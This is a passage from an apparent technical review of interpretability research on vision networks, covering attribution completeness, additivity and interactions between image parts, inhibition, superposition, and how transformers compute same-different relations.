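A test on the features of earlier layers is closer to a circuit explanation than a test on patches. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* examines how well attributions to a layer add up to a later response, a property called completeness. The attribution to each unit is its activation $h_i$ times the gradient of the response f with respect to it, and the total is

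$$E(x) = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i}\, h_i$$

The test covers 20 randomly chosen logits in several networks and every image in ImageNet's validation set. For most layers, the correlation between E and the logit is close to 1. It weakens in the earliest layers and collapses when the attributions go back to the pixels. It also drops significantly when the attributions pass through batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts each unit's values.

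The high correlations are less surprising because ReLU networks are piecewise linear. For a given on/off pattern of the ReLUs, the logit equals E plus a constant that depends on the biases of the layers in between. A high correlation therefore means this constant varies little from image to image, or rises and falls with the logit. The constant includes more biases when the attributions are taken at earlier layers, and batch normalisation adds more shifts to it, which may explain where the correlation fails.

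A high correlation does not establish additivity across combinations of parts. The AND unit ReLU(a + b − 1.5) shows why.

| Parts present | Response | Gradient for a and b | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| a alone | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| b alone | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.5 | 1, 1 | 2 |

Across these four images, E and the response have a correlation of exactly 1, even though E is four times too large for the last image and the unit has an interaction of 0.5. The gradient varies between images, so the attribution to a is 0 when b is absent and 1 when b is present. E therefore already includes the effect of the interaction, and its correlation with the response can't rule the interaction out.

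An additive explanation has to predict the response to one image from the attributions for another. The attributions for the image that contains both parts predict that removing b will lower the response by 1, but the response actually falls by 0.5. The completeness test recomputes the gradient for every image, so it doesn't check predictions from one image to another. It was meant only to find images that strongly excite and inhibit a feature at the same time, and a correlation is enough for ranking images.

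### Combinations that training left out

*When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) presents a theory of what kernel models can compute on combinations that were absent from their training. These models pass the input through a fixed transformation and learn only the weights of a final sum. Some neural networks, especially very wide ones, behave approximately like kernel models.

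The output of a kernel model for a new input x is a weighted sum of its similarities K to the training examples:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i K(x, x_i)$$

Lippl and Stachenfeld consider inputs made of components, such as a colour and a shape, and assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. A red circle is then as similar to a blue circle as to a red square. A training example can affect the model's output for a new input only through the components the two inputs share, so the output is a sum of one value for each component of the new input and one for each combination of those components that occurred in training. They call this conjunction-wise additivity.

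With two components, the response to a pair from the training set is

$$f = f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2) + f_{12}(z_1, z_2)$$

up to a constant. For a pair that training left out, the last term disappears and the response is $f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2)$. The model can learn any interaction at all among familiar pairs, but it has to be additive on new ones. With three components it has more freedom, because it can reuse an interaction between two components if it has met those two together, even when the third is new.

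This rules out some tasks altogether. A kernel model of this type can't infer that A matches C from learning that A matches B and B matches C, because matching is an interaction. Suppose there are two classes, each with one item that can appear first in a pair and one that can appear second, and the output is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The four possible pairs give 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2, which no sum of separate values for the two items can reproduce.

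Even when the right answer is additive, the model may get the sizes wrong. Lippl and Stachenfeld study a task in which each component has a hidden value and the model has to add the two values. During training, the model spreads the credit between the separate terms and the pair term. The pair term is missing for a new pair, so the prediction is too small. They call this a memorisation leak, and under some symmetry conditions they derive the factor by which it shrinks the prediction:

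$$m = \frac{pS}{1 + (p-2)S}$$

Here p is the number of values that appear in all their pairings during training, and S measures how strongly the model's internal representation encodes each component separately. S is ½ if the representation has no units for specific pairs. In one of the paper's examples, S is 0.4 and p is 1, so m is ⅔ and the model predicts 4 when the true sum is 6. If p rises to 4, m rises to about 0.89.

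Because of the leak, a network's behaviour on familiar combinations is a biased guide to its behaviour on new ones, which matters for compositional explanations. A researcher who fits an additive explanation to familiar pairs could credit the parts with some of the pair term's effect, and then overestimate the response to a new pair.

Lippl and Stachenfeld tested how far the theory applies to trained vision networks, which are not kernel models. They built inputs by joining handwritten digits from MNIST or small photographs from CIFAR-10. They trained convolutional networks on the digits, and residual networks and vision transformers on the photographs. One task was to add hidden values. In another, one image determined which of two others gave the answer.

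The additivity score measures how well a linear regression fits each network's outputs, averaged over all inputs with the same combination of categories. The regression has an indicator for each category and for combinations that occurred in training. The score is the regression's R², the share of the variation it accounts for, and a score of 1 means that the outputs are fully conjunction-wise additive. On combinations left out of training, the scores were generally very high. They were substantially lower when the test also included the training combinations, where the theory allows larger departures from additivity.

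The networks also showed the memorisation leak. Their predictions for new pairs rose roughly in proportion to the true sums but were too small, and larger training sets reduced the error.

These are the most encouraging results for additivity on new combinations, but they come from small networks on artificial tasks. The tasks have conjunction-wise additive solutions, so a network that learned the right answer would also score highly. Averaging over images removes any interaction that depends on the specific digit or photograph. In the task with three images, R² can be high even if two of them interact strongly, because the regression includes terms for familiar pairs.

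The digit experiments support Brendel and Bethge's finding about distance. When the digits were closer together, an intermediate layer of the convolutional networks encoded specific pairs more strongly, and the leak was larger. Distance had a much subtler effect in vision transformers. Lippl and Stachenfeld also prove that an untrained ReLU network encodes only complete combinations in the limit of infinite depth. This is consistent with the stronger interactions in deeper networks, although trained networks may behave differently.

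Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, work out what features a network needs to handle new combinations of concepts well. They assume that a linear classifier reads concepts from the embedding, the vector the network computes for an image. The classifier must work on every combination after training on only some of them, and its probabilities must not depend on which valid training set it was trained on. For concepts with two values and a standard training method, they prove that the embedding must be a sum of one vector per concept, and that changing different concepts must shift the embedding in perpendicular directions.

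One training set in the proof contains a starting image and, for each of k concepts, one image that changes only that concept, for a total of just k + 1 examples. With two concepts, these are three of the four images in the interaction test. An embedding is additive when those three determine the fourth.

Uselis and colleagues looked for this structure in CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match images with captions, and in DINO, which learns from images alone. They found that the embeddings split partly into separate terms for each concept, and that models with more of this structure did better on unseen combinations. The theorem shows only that ideal generalisation requires additivity. Real models often fail on unusual combinations, and the part of an embedding that these terms don't account for can contain interactions. The concepts are things like the presence of a cat or a person, and Uselis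 and colleagues acknowledge that a list of them doesn't capture how the objects relate, such as which one is on top of the other.

### Sums over components and sums over image parts

In every transformer, trained or untrained, the final residual stream vector is exactly the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the attention heads and MLP blocks. If the last normalisation is treated as a fixed scaling, each logit is also a sum with one term per component. This sum over components is not evidence about how the network combines features such as wheels and windows, because each head's term can depend non-linearly on the whole image, and a sum of such terms can contain interactions of any size between features.

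A head's output can be divided further. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, write it as a sum over the patches v that the head reads:

$$\text{output} = \sum_v s_v\,(v W + b)$$

where W and b are fixed and $s_v$ is the attention weight. It is tempting to read each term as the contribution of one part of the image. But after the first layer, the vector for a patch also contains information from other patches. *SAP-ViT* (2026), which presents a transformer for medical images, makes this point about models that predict from a weighted sum of their final patch vectors. Such a prediction is additive over the final vectors, but the location of an influential vector need not be the location of the evidence. The model's own method for tracing the vectors back to the input gives only an approximate association.

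A masking experiment in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) suggests that this mixing can be substantial. Vision transformers usually have a class token, an extra vector that collects information for the final prediction. The experiment gave each patch a score related to how strongly its features matched the class token, then masked patches in the input image. Removing up to 70% of the patches, starting with the highest scores, did not reduce accuracy, and in the transformer ViT-B/16 it could raise accuracy by 1.2%. Removing 70% starting with the lowest scores reduced accuracy by as much as 60%. Most of the high-scoring patches were background, and the paper's explanation is that information about the object had spread into them. The experiment removed patches only in groups, so it doesn't test whether their effects add.

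To prevent mixing between patches, Jeanneret and colleagues designed HiT, a transformer whose image patches never exchange information through attention. Only the class token attends to the patches, and it never passes through an MLP block. The class score is then a sum of one term for each patch in each layer, and adding up each patch's terms gives a map of where the evidence lies. However, the later layers average neighbouring patches, and the map divides the credit equally among them.

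Even this sum need not be additive over image parts, because the attention weights still depend on the other patches. Suppose two patches each have a value of 4 for "car" and an attention weight of ½, while the rest of the image receives no attention. Each patch contributes 2, for a total of 4. Replacing one with a blank patch that receives no attention raises the other's weight to 1, so the total stays at 4. Replacing both with blanks that have a value of 0 gives a total of 0. The interaction is 4 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −4, as large in magnitude as the original response, even though the contributions sum exactly to the response for each of the four images.

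## Inhibition and what a list of exciting parts leaves out

An explanation of a detector usually names the parts that excite it, such as wheels and windows for a car detector. In *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) call this account "composition-by-parts" and argue that it is "fundamentally incomplete" because it omits inhibition. About half the weights in a typical network are negative. They propose that detectors have an "inhibitory feature surround" that makes them selective, which lets a network build many different detectors. They report that "virtual lesioning" of inhibitory connections supports this, but their conference abstract gives no numbers.

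A longer paper from the same group, *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images*, uses the example of a banana detector that doesn't respond to duck bills. Knowing that yellow, curved shapes excite the detector doesn't explain why a yellow, curved duck bill leaves it inactive.

The simplest unit with this kind of selectivity computes ReLU(a − b), where a might be a yellow curve and b a duck's eye.

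| Parts present | Pre-activation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| a alone | 1 | 1 |
| b alone | −1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

On its own, b has no visible effect, but it cancels a when both are present. The interaction is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1. Anyone who tested the parts one at a time would conclude that only a matters and wrongly predict a response of 1 to both.

Attribution can miss b too. The images that excite the unit most don't contain b, so b gets a score of 0 on them. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation. To find such concepts, they compute the attributions for a class on images from other classes, where the inhibiting features are present and receive negative scores.

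Their experiment with a convolutional classifier of skin lesions shows how much this omission can matter. In the training images, every benign lesion came with a colourful patch and no malignant lesion did. A standard correction trains the network to give the patch little attribution for "benign". The corrected network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 17% of those with one, and its attributions showed that the patch still inhibited the "malignant" output. Training against that inhibition as well raised the 17% figure to 43%, so the network still missed more than half of the malignant lesions with a patch.

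### The images that inhibit a unit most

*Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* argues against studying inhibition by collecting the images that give a unit its lowest pre-activations, because the ReLU discards how negative a value is. Pre-activations of −1 and −100 both become 0, so later layers receive the same value from a mildly inhibiting image and a strongly inhibiting one. Negative weights change the unit's output only on images that would otherwise excite it. In the table above, the image with b alone is the most inhibiting, but removing b from it would leave the response at 0.

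The images that inhibit a feature can also be hard for people to relate to it. In the first layer of InceptionV1, they look roughly like the most exciting images with the colours reversed. For example, a feature excited by orange above black is inhibited by black above orange. In late layers, the two sets of images seem unrelated.

*Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* tested this impression on 48 people, using 15 features each from the first layer, mixed4a and mixed5a. For each feature, participants saw six image crops that strongly excited it, then tried to pick the most exciting and the most inhibiting of nine new crops. The other seven crops had activations closer to the average. Participants were good at finding the exciting crop in all three layers. They were significantly better at finding the inhibiting crop in the first layer than in the two later ones (p ≈ 0.00001).

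So people can't easily infer what inhibits a late feature from what excites it. The inhibiting images may still be meaningful, since participants never saw a set of them for one feature and had no chance to spot a common theme.

Hesse and colleagues found evidence that they do carry information. For each channel (a unit and its copies across the image) in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a 48×48-pixel patch into a random corner of each. The patches were either random or the ones that activated the channel least. The table gives the mean activations.

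| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

In the two convolutional networks, the least activating patches removed most of the activation, while random patches removed little. The effect was much smaller in the vision transformer. When Hesse and colleagues inspected important channels in ResNet-50, they repeatedly found that a channel excited by one class was inhibited by patches from a closely related class. For example, a channel that helps to recognise Border Collies is inhibited by features of Leonbergers, another dog breed. The researchers present this pattern as qualitative evidence from a few illustrated cases.

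The two studies are compatible. An inhibiting patch is most informative when the rest of the image excites the unit, and pasting the patch into a photograph that excites the unit creates that situation artificially.

### Finding images that excite and inhibit at once

Some photographs contain both kinds of feature already. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* calls these maximally tense images and finds them through attributions to an earlier layer. It computes the activation-times-gradient attributions of the completeness test for the detector's pre-activation, then adds up the positive ones and the negative ones separately. With $S_i$ for the attribution to earlier unit i, the two sums are

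$$E^+ = \sum_i \max(S_i, 0), \qquad E^- = \sum_i \max(-S_i, 0)$$

In ReLU(a − b), a alone gives E⁺ = 1 and E⁻ = 0, and b alone gives the reverse. With both present, both sums are 1, but the response is 0, as it is for a blank image. Splitting the attributions therefore distinguishes an image with nothing relevant in it from one where excitation and inhibition cancel. The split is useful only if E⁺ − E⁻ tracks the pre-activation, which is why the paper first tested completeness.

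The method selects the images with the largest total attribution, E⁺ + E⁻, among those whose pre-activation is close to zero. The near-zero pre-activation ensures that the two sums nearly balance.

Finally, the method makes one picture of what excites the detector in a given photograph and another of what inhibits it. It keeps only the positive attributions, or only the negative ones with their signs reversed, as a target vector S. It then adjusts an image x, starting from noise or from the photograph itself, to maximise

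$$\frac{(h(x)\cdot S)^{p+1}}{(\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert S\rVert)^p}$$

where h(x) is the list of activations in the earlier layer. This is the dot product of h(x) and S, multiplied by a power of the cosine of the angle between them. The dot product alone would reward strong activations that point in a partly wrong direction. The cosine alone would reward activations in the right direction even if they were too faint to matter.

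As a check, the paper made such pictures for 20 random units in each of five layers of InceptionV1. Pictures of the exciting side raised the unit's pre-activation and those of the inhibiting side lowered it, so the method at least finds features with the expected effects.

An "attribution atlas" extends the method from single photographs to a whole dataset. It selects the 10,000 images with the largest attributions from a set of 100,000, places those with similar attributions near each other on a map, and draws a picture for each region. In the atlas for unit mixed3b:9, smooth, low-frequency patterns appear to inhibit the unit. The informative regions are those that combine these patterns with exciting ones, because the inhibition there keeps the activation moderate.

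### Two kinds of tension in a curve detector

The paper's case study is mixed3b:379, one of InceptionV1's curve detectors. The images that excite it most contain curves in one orientation, and those that inhibit it most contain curves in the opposite orientation. This agrees with the negative weights Olah and colleagues found between opposing curve detectors. Patches of uniform colour give almost no attribution of either sign.

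The paper locates the two influences in the tense images by adding up the positive and negative attributions separately at each position. In one group, each image contains a curve that excites the detector, always at about the same position and orientation, and another curve elsewhere that inhibits it. A compositional explanation can easily represent this by listing the inhibiting curve with a negative sign and a position.

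In another group, strong excitation and inhibition come from the same part of the image, so the two maps overlap and neither shows what in that part excites and what inhibits. Separating them requires looking at which earlier units are active there and drawing two pictures, one for excitation and one for inhibition.

Mixed signs across positions seem to be common in early layers. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) measured how each channel in ResNet-50 contributed, at every position, to the score of the top class, then summed the positive and negative contributions separately. In early layers, channels with large positive totals also had large negative ones, but this correlation weakened with depth. A single net score for an early channel can therefore hide a lot of cancellation. The paper measured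 effects on the network's output, though, so its result doesn't show how inhibition works within an individual detector.

### Does a circle detector suppress corners separately?

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, had earlier traced excitation and inhibition to particular connections by removing the rest of the network. They worked with convolutional kernels, the small grids of weights that each connect one unit to another. They scored a kernel by the average size of

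$$\left| a\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a} \right|$$

where a is the kernel's output at one position and f is the target unit's activation. The absolute value means that a strongly inhibiting kernel scores as highly as a strongly exciting one. They added up the scores over a set of images, kept the highest-scoring kernels and set the others to zero, without any retraining.

A circuit for unit conv3:56 in AlexNet that keeps only 13 of the 12,864 earlier kernels still produces activations that correlate highly with the original ones over 2,000 images. The unit's feature visualization looks complicated, but the reduced circuit appears mainly to detect a magenta dot right of centre.

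Each score estimates the effect of removing one kernel while all the others stay, but the procedure removes thousands at once. Hamblin and colleagues also tried recalculating the scores over ten rounds of removal, and this preserved the activations about equally well.

To extract a subcircuit, they calculated the scores for one image or a small set of similar images. They tested this on conv4:53, an AlexNet unit that seems to detect concentric circles, using quarter-circle arcs of many sizes and orientations, which mostly activated the unit. A subcircuit extracted for one arc still responded to arcs of other sizes in the same orientation, but no longer responded to other orientations. A subcircuit for an arc in a different orientation behaved the same way. Less than 10% of all the kernels in the two subcircuits were in both.

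The next probe was a set of right-angled corners matched to the arcs. Each corner is tangent to its matching arc at both ends, so it might partly excite the detectors that respond to the arc. Hamblin and colleagues suspected that the network has dedicated subcircuits for inhibiting corners, since otherwise the unit might respond to squares as well as circles.

The unit's activation was negative for corners of all sizes and orientations. Subcircuits extracted for two different corners preserved this inhibition across sizes and again overlapped by less than 10%. Each also inhibited the unit's response to corners rotated by 90°. Hamblin and colleagues suggest this happens because sliding one of a corner's two lines gives the same shape as turning the corner by 90°, and a convolutional network detects a line wherever it appears.

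These experiments separate the subcircuits for different corners, but not the suppression of corners from the detection of arcs. That would require the overlap between an arc subcircuit and a corner subcircuit, which Hamblin and colleagues don't report. The same kernels could excite the unit when their inputs form an arc and inhibit it when they form a corner. A negative bias could also contribute to the negative activations, even without inhibition from the corners.

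Each probe contained either an arc or a corner. A corner alone corresponds to b alone in ReLU(a − b), so the results don't show how much a corner would reduce the response to an arc in the same image.

### When superposition looks like inhibition

A tense image isn't proof that inhibition helps define the feature, because superposition can produce the same pattern. Suppose two units store three features that rarely occur together. A wheel activates the first unit, a bird activates the second, and a dog activates both. A wheel detector in the next layer computes ReLU(u₁ − u₂).

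| Image | u₁ | u₂ | Wheel detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bird | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wheel and dog | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Wheel and bird | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The dog image is maximally tense for the wheel detector, with E⁺ and E⁻ both equal to 1. But the detector needs to subtract u₂ only because dogs and wheels share the first unit. If each feature had its own unit, dogs would neither excite nor inhibit the wheel detector.

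*Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* demonstrates the effect in trained toy models. One set of models learned to compute the absolute values of six inputs that were usually zero. This takes 12 hidden units, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With 12 units, each input excited only its own output. With 10, 8 or 6 units, inputs both excited and inhibited unrelated outputs. Excitation exceeded inhibition only for the correct output, so the models still gave the right answers when one input was active. Their errors grew as more inputs became active together.

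A second model computed XOR for six pairs of inputs, a function that requires inhibition even without superposition. When the model had 12 hidden units, turning on both inputs of a pair produced excitation from a unit that acted as an OR and inhibition from one that acted as an AND. Models with fewer units also showed excitation and inhibition between unrelated pairs. A researcher looking only at the attributions couldn't tell these effects from the inhibition that computes XOR.

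One clue is whether the same images are tense for many different features. If the network represents a dog across many shared units, an image of a dog should excite and inhibit almost everything in the next layer. The paper selects m images for each of n features and divides the number of distinct images by nm. If 20 features each select 100 images, the result is 1 when no image repeats and 0.05 when they all select the same 100.

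In InceptionV1, the images that most excited each feature were almost all different from those for other features, at every depth. The images with the largest attributions were shared between features much more in deeper layers. Many of the shared images showed a single obvious subject, such as a dog's face, a bird or an emergency vehicle. The paper takes this as a sign of superposition, since the images didn't contain many different objects, which might have made them relevant to many detectors for ordinary reasons. That is plausible, but a dog's face could also be relevant to many detectors in a network that has to distinguish more than a hundred dog breeds.

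The four-image interaction test is a more direct comparison. In the invented example, adding a dog to a wheel leaves the wheel detector at 1 because the dog's excitation and inhibition cancel, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0. In ReLU(a − b), adding b removes the response to a, so the interaction is −1. But the test fails for birds because they only inhibit the wheel detector. Adding a bird to a wheel also gives an interaction of −1, even though this inhibition is an accident of storage.

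Removing the negative weight in a virtual lesion would make the wheel detector start responding to dogs, and a similar lesion might make a banana detector start responding to duck bills. Both detectors would become less selective, so virtual lesioning can show that a negative weight is useful but not why the network needs it.

Researchers could instead try to undo the superposition by rewriting the activations as cleaner features, for example with sparse autoencoders. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* considers this probably necessary for understanding inhibition in deep layers. But clean features may still have misleading connections. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies interference weights, which are connections that exist only as a side effect of superposition. A later note in the online Transformer Circuits Thread found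 such weights in a small trained language model by measuring how removing a connection changed the training loss. Helpful and harmful connections occurred at all sizes, so large weights were not reliably the important ones.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) removes many connections together, because their combined effect can differ from the sum of their separate effects. In a toy model of interference weights, its ranking of connections produced a subset that performed better than the full model, which suggests that some of the removed connections were hurting performance. No comparable experiment has yet appeared for the car or dog detectors in InceptionV1.

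Superposition also doesn't always require inhibition. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), whose data include text, shows that when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange them so that their overlap strengthens the correct signal. The wheel example assumes instead that the features sharing a unit rarely occur together.

### Inhibition in the dog-head circuit

Research on circuits has studied inhibition. Olah and colleagues report that the first recurring pattern their project identified was "using negative weights for specialization". Besides the curve detectors, their main example is a circuit for dog heads that spans four layers of InceptionV1.

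For three layers, the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each step, the pathways inhibit each other, which sharpens the contrast between them. Units that respond to a head with a neck, for example, detect the head only on the correct side. The next layer combines the pathways into units that respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised by this arrangement, because the network could have responded to a jumble of eyes, fur and snout without distinguishing the two directions. Some connections bypass the pathways and feed the later head detectors more directly.

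A simplified version shows how this inhibition affects additivity. Let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, and let k be the strength of the inhibition between the pathways. The combined response is

$$\text{ReLU}(l - kr) + \text{ReLU}(r - kl)$$

When only one head is present, the response is 1. When both are present, it is 2(1 − k) for any k between 0 and 1, so the interaction is −2k. Without inhibition (k = 0), the circuit adds the two heads. With k = ½ it acts as an OR, and with k = 1 it acts as an XOR. We can't tell where the real circuit falls on this scale without measuring its response to both heads together.

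Hesse and colleagues describe the inhibition found in such circuits as anecdotal and limited to small examples. That is a fair criticism of the amount of evidence available in 2020, but circuit explanations can still include inhibition. The objection that composition-by-parts is incomplete therefore applies mainly to explanations that list only exciting parts.

Within one layer, the pre-activation is an exact sum, so a list of exciting parts can be completed by adding the missing parts with negative signs. Inhibition causes a harder problem when it acts in an earlier layer, as in the dog-head circuit. If k is 1, a left-facing head raises the final response when it appears alone and lowers it when a right-facing head is already there. No single signed contribution for the left-facing head can describe both effects, even if the explanation includes every inhibiting part.

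## Sensitivity to the arrangement of parts

A detector can be additive and still respond differently when parts swap places. Suppose a car template adds 3 for windows in the upper half of its view and subtracts 1 for windows in the lower half. For wheels, it subtracts 1 in the upper half and adds 3 in the lower half. The template is additive because it sums one term per part, even though each term depends on that part's position. The table compares it with a second hypothetical detector that does not respond to either part alone.

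| Parts shown | Template | Conjunction detector |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Windows above | 3 | 0 |
| Wheels below | 3 | 0 |
| Windows above, wheels below | 6 | 6 |
| Windows below | −1 | 0 |
| Wheels above | −1 | 0 |
| Wheels above, windows below | −2 | −2 |

Swapping the parts lowers both detectors' responses from 6 to −2, so researchers can't distinguish the detectors by swapping alone. They also have to measure the response to each part by itself, in the same position it has in the full image. The template's interaction is 6 − 3 − 3 + 0 = 0 for the normal car and −2 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 0 for the swapped one, while the conjunction detector's interactions are 6 and −2. Comparing the swapped car with the parts in their normal positions would give the template a false interaction of −2 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −8.

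The effect of a swap divides exactly into two amounts. With A and B for the parts in their normal positions and A′ and B′ for the parts in swapped positions,

$$\begin{aligned} f(A,B) - f(A',B') = {} & \big[f(A) + f(B) - f(A') - f(B')\big] \\ & + \big[I(A,B) - I(A',B')\big] \end{aligned}$$

The first bracket is the effect of position on single parts, and the second is the change in the interaction between parts. Both detectors have a swap effect of 8, which comes entirely from the first bracket in the template and entirely from the second in the conjunction detector. An additive explanation could therefore account for why InceptionV1's car unit responds more strongly when windows are above wheels.

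### Recognising an arrangement anywhere in the image

The template can distinguish layouts additively only because its response to a single part depends on the part's position. If windows alone produced the same response anywhere in the image, and wheels alone did too, an additive response to both would be the sum of two constants, whatever the layout. A detector that responds to each part alone in the same way everywhere but still distinguishes layouts must therefore have an interaction between the parts in at least one layout.

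Many convolutional classifiers nearly meet this condition because they apply the same weights at every location and average the results before classifying. If the template were purely linear, the sum of its responses over the image would not depend on how the parts were arranged. Windows would add 3 at the location where they fall in the template's upper half and −1 where they fall in its lower half, for a total of 2 wherever they are in the image. Wheels would also total 2, and both together would total 4 in either layout.

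Adding a threshold lets the total distinguish the two layouts. With the bias of −4 from the earlier invented car unit, followed by a ReLU, a location with windows above and wheels below gives 3 + 3 − 4 = 2, and every other location gives 0. The total is also 0 for either part alone and for the swapped car, while the normal car has an interaction of +2.

Each template also covers only one arrangement. In *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks*, Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021) describe static filter templates as the simplest way to combine evidence over space. They doubt that a fixed set could realistically cover all smooth closed contours, because edges can form so many. Connections between neighbouring units in the same layer, which pass signals back and forth over time, might group edges more flexibly.

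### Relations that no sum can represent

Some relations defeat every additive explanation. "Same or different" is one, as Lippl and Stachenfeld's matching task showed. If two objects can each be A or B, any additive f satisfies

$$f(AA) + f(BB) = f(AB) + f(BA)$$

because both sides add up the same terms. A detector that gives 1 for "same" and 0 for "different" has 1 + 1 on the left and 0 + 0 on the right, so additivity requires 2 = 0.

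The proof holds however complicated the term for each object is, so better features of each object don't help. Applying a threshold to the sum doesn't help either. If both matching pairs had sums above a threshold t and both mismatched pairs had sums at or below it, the matching sums would total more than 2t and the mismatched sums at most 2t, but the two totals are equal.

The proof no longer applies once two ReLUs are allowed. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a) is 1 when they match and 0 when they differ. A product also works. If the objects are coded as +1 and −1 instead, (1 + ab)/2 gives the same values.

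An additive score can detect some other relations, such as "above". The height of the windows minus the height of the wheels is positive whenever the windows are higher, so a threshold at zero is enough. This doesn't contradict the earlier argument about layouts, because the score's response to windows alone depends on their height.

### How vision transformers compare objects

Networks have often had difficulty classifying objects as the same or different. According to *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), earlier networks generalised only to images like those in training, or needed architectures that were built for relations and less suited to other visual tasks.

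In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) studied how vision transformers make the comparison. In the simpler of their two tasks, an image contains two objects, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, and the network decides whether they match in both. In the harder task, an image contains two pairs of objects, and the network judges whether each pair matches, then whether the two judgements agree.

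In the simplest version of the harder task, with two possible objects coded as +1 and −1, the correct answer is the product of the four objects' values. Changing any one object flips the answer, whatever the other three are. No sum of terms that each leave out one object can reproduce this, so the task requires a four-way interaction.

After further training on these tasks, versions of CLIP and DINOv2 were at least 97% accurate on new test images. Lepori and colleagues measured where the models' attention heads took information from. In CLIP, heads in the first half of the network mostly kept attention within each object. Attention between the two objects in a pair peaked around layer 5 or 6, and in the harder task, attention between pairs peaked later.

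The early layers stored shape and colour in separate sets of directions. When the researchers replaced only the colour part of one object's representation with another's, the network's answer changed as if only the colour had changed. These edits stopped working from layer 5 onwards.

Lepori and colleagues tested how general the comparison was by giving both objects artificial shape or colour vectors, either identical or different. The network's judgements followed the edit best when the vectors were sums of real ones, and less well when they were averages between real ones. With random vectors, the edit failed completely. The network had therefore learned a comparison that extends beyond memorised pairs of objects but does not work on all vectors.

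In the harder task, a linear classifier could decode whether each pair was "same" or "different" from layer 5 onwards. Adding the direction for "different" to a matching pair at layer 5 made the network treat the pair as mismatched. The same edit failed in deeper layers, even though the classifier could still decode "same" or "different" there. This suggests that the information remained in the objects' patches after the network had stopped using those patches as its source.

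At layer 5, "same" is therefore a separate feature, and a circuit explanation can list it as an input to later steps. The non-additive step is the one that computes it. Lepori and colleagues leave identifying the heads and MLP blocks responsible to future work. Of the pretrained networks they tested, only CLIP and DINOv2 showed this feature clearly.

They also trained transformers from scratch, some with extra objectives that encouraged separate directions for shape and colour, or attention that moved first within objects and then between them.

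| Task | Extra objective | Test accuracy | Accuracy on new shape–colour combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | None | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Two objects | Separate directions | 94.6% | 86.1% |
| Two objects | Staged attention | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Two pairs | None | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Two pairs | Separate directions | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Two pairs | Staged attention | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Two pairs | Both | 94.1% | 77.4% |

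Either objective alone was enough for the simple comparison, but the harder task required both. Separate features for each object were useful but not enough to produce the relation between the pairs.

Vision-language models show a similar order, with objects before relations. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) showed such models two sample pictures that shared a made-up name and a pattern, such as small-large-small sizes. The model then chose which of two new pictures had the same name. One repeated the pattern with new objects, and the other reused the objects but broke the pattern. In the Gemma-4 family, the smallest model chose the picture that repeated the pattern 26.3% of the time, and the largest chose it 100% of the time.

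In the larger Qwen3.5 models, early layers represented pictures as similar when they shared objects, and later layers when they shared a pattern. In Gemma-4-26B, the head with the strongest effect in favour of the pattern was in layer 28, and the strongest in favour of the objects was in layer 12. Setting the three strongest pattern heads to zero reduced the model's direct answers to chance, but the model still chose the pattern every time when it wrote out its reasoning first. Minegishi and colleagues use "circuit" for layers and heads with a distinct effect, not for a fully worked-out subgraph, so their results don't show how the heads compute the pattern.

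### Which parts belong together

Lists of features also leave out which features belong to the same object. A picture of a red circle beside a blue square contains the same features as a picture of a blue circle beside a red square. A detector that adds a fixed amount for each feature, wherever it occurs, can't distinguish the two pictures.

Attention provides a suitable interaction. Before normalisation, the score that determines how much patch i takes from patch j is

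$$q_i^\top k_j = h_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K h_j$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the patches' vectors and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are fixed weights. The score is a weighted sum of products, each with one feature from either patch, so it can be high when two patches match.

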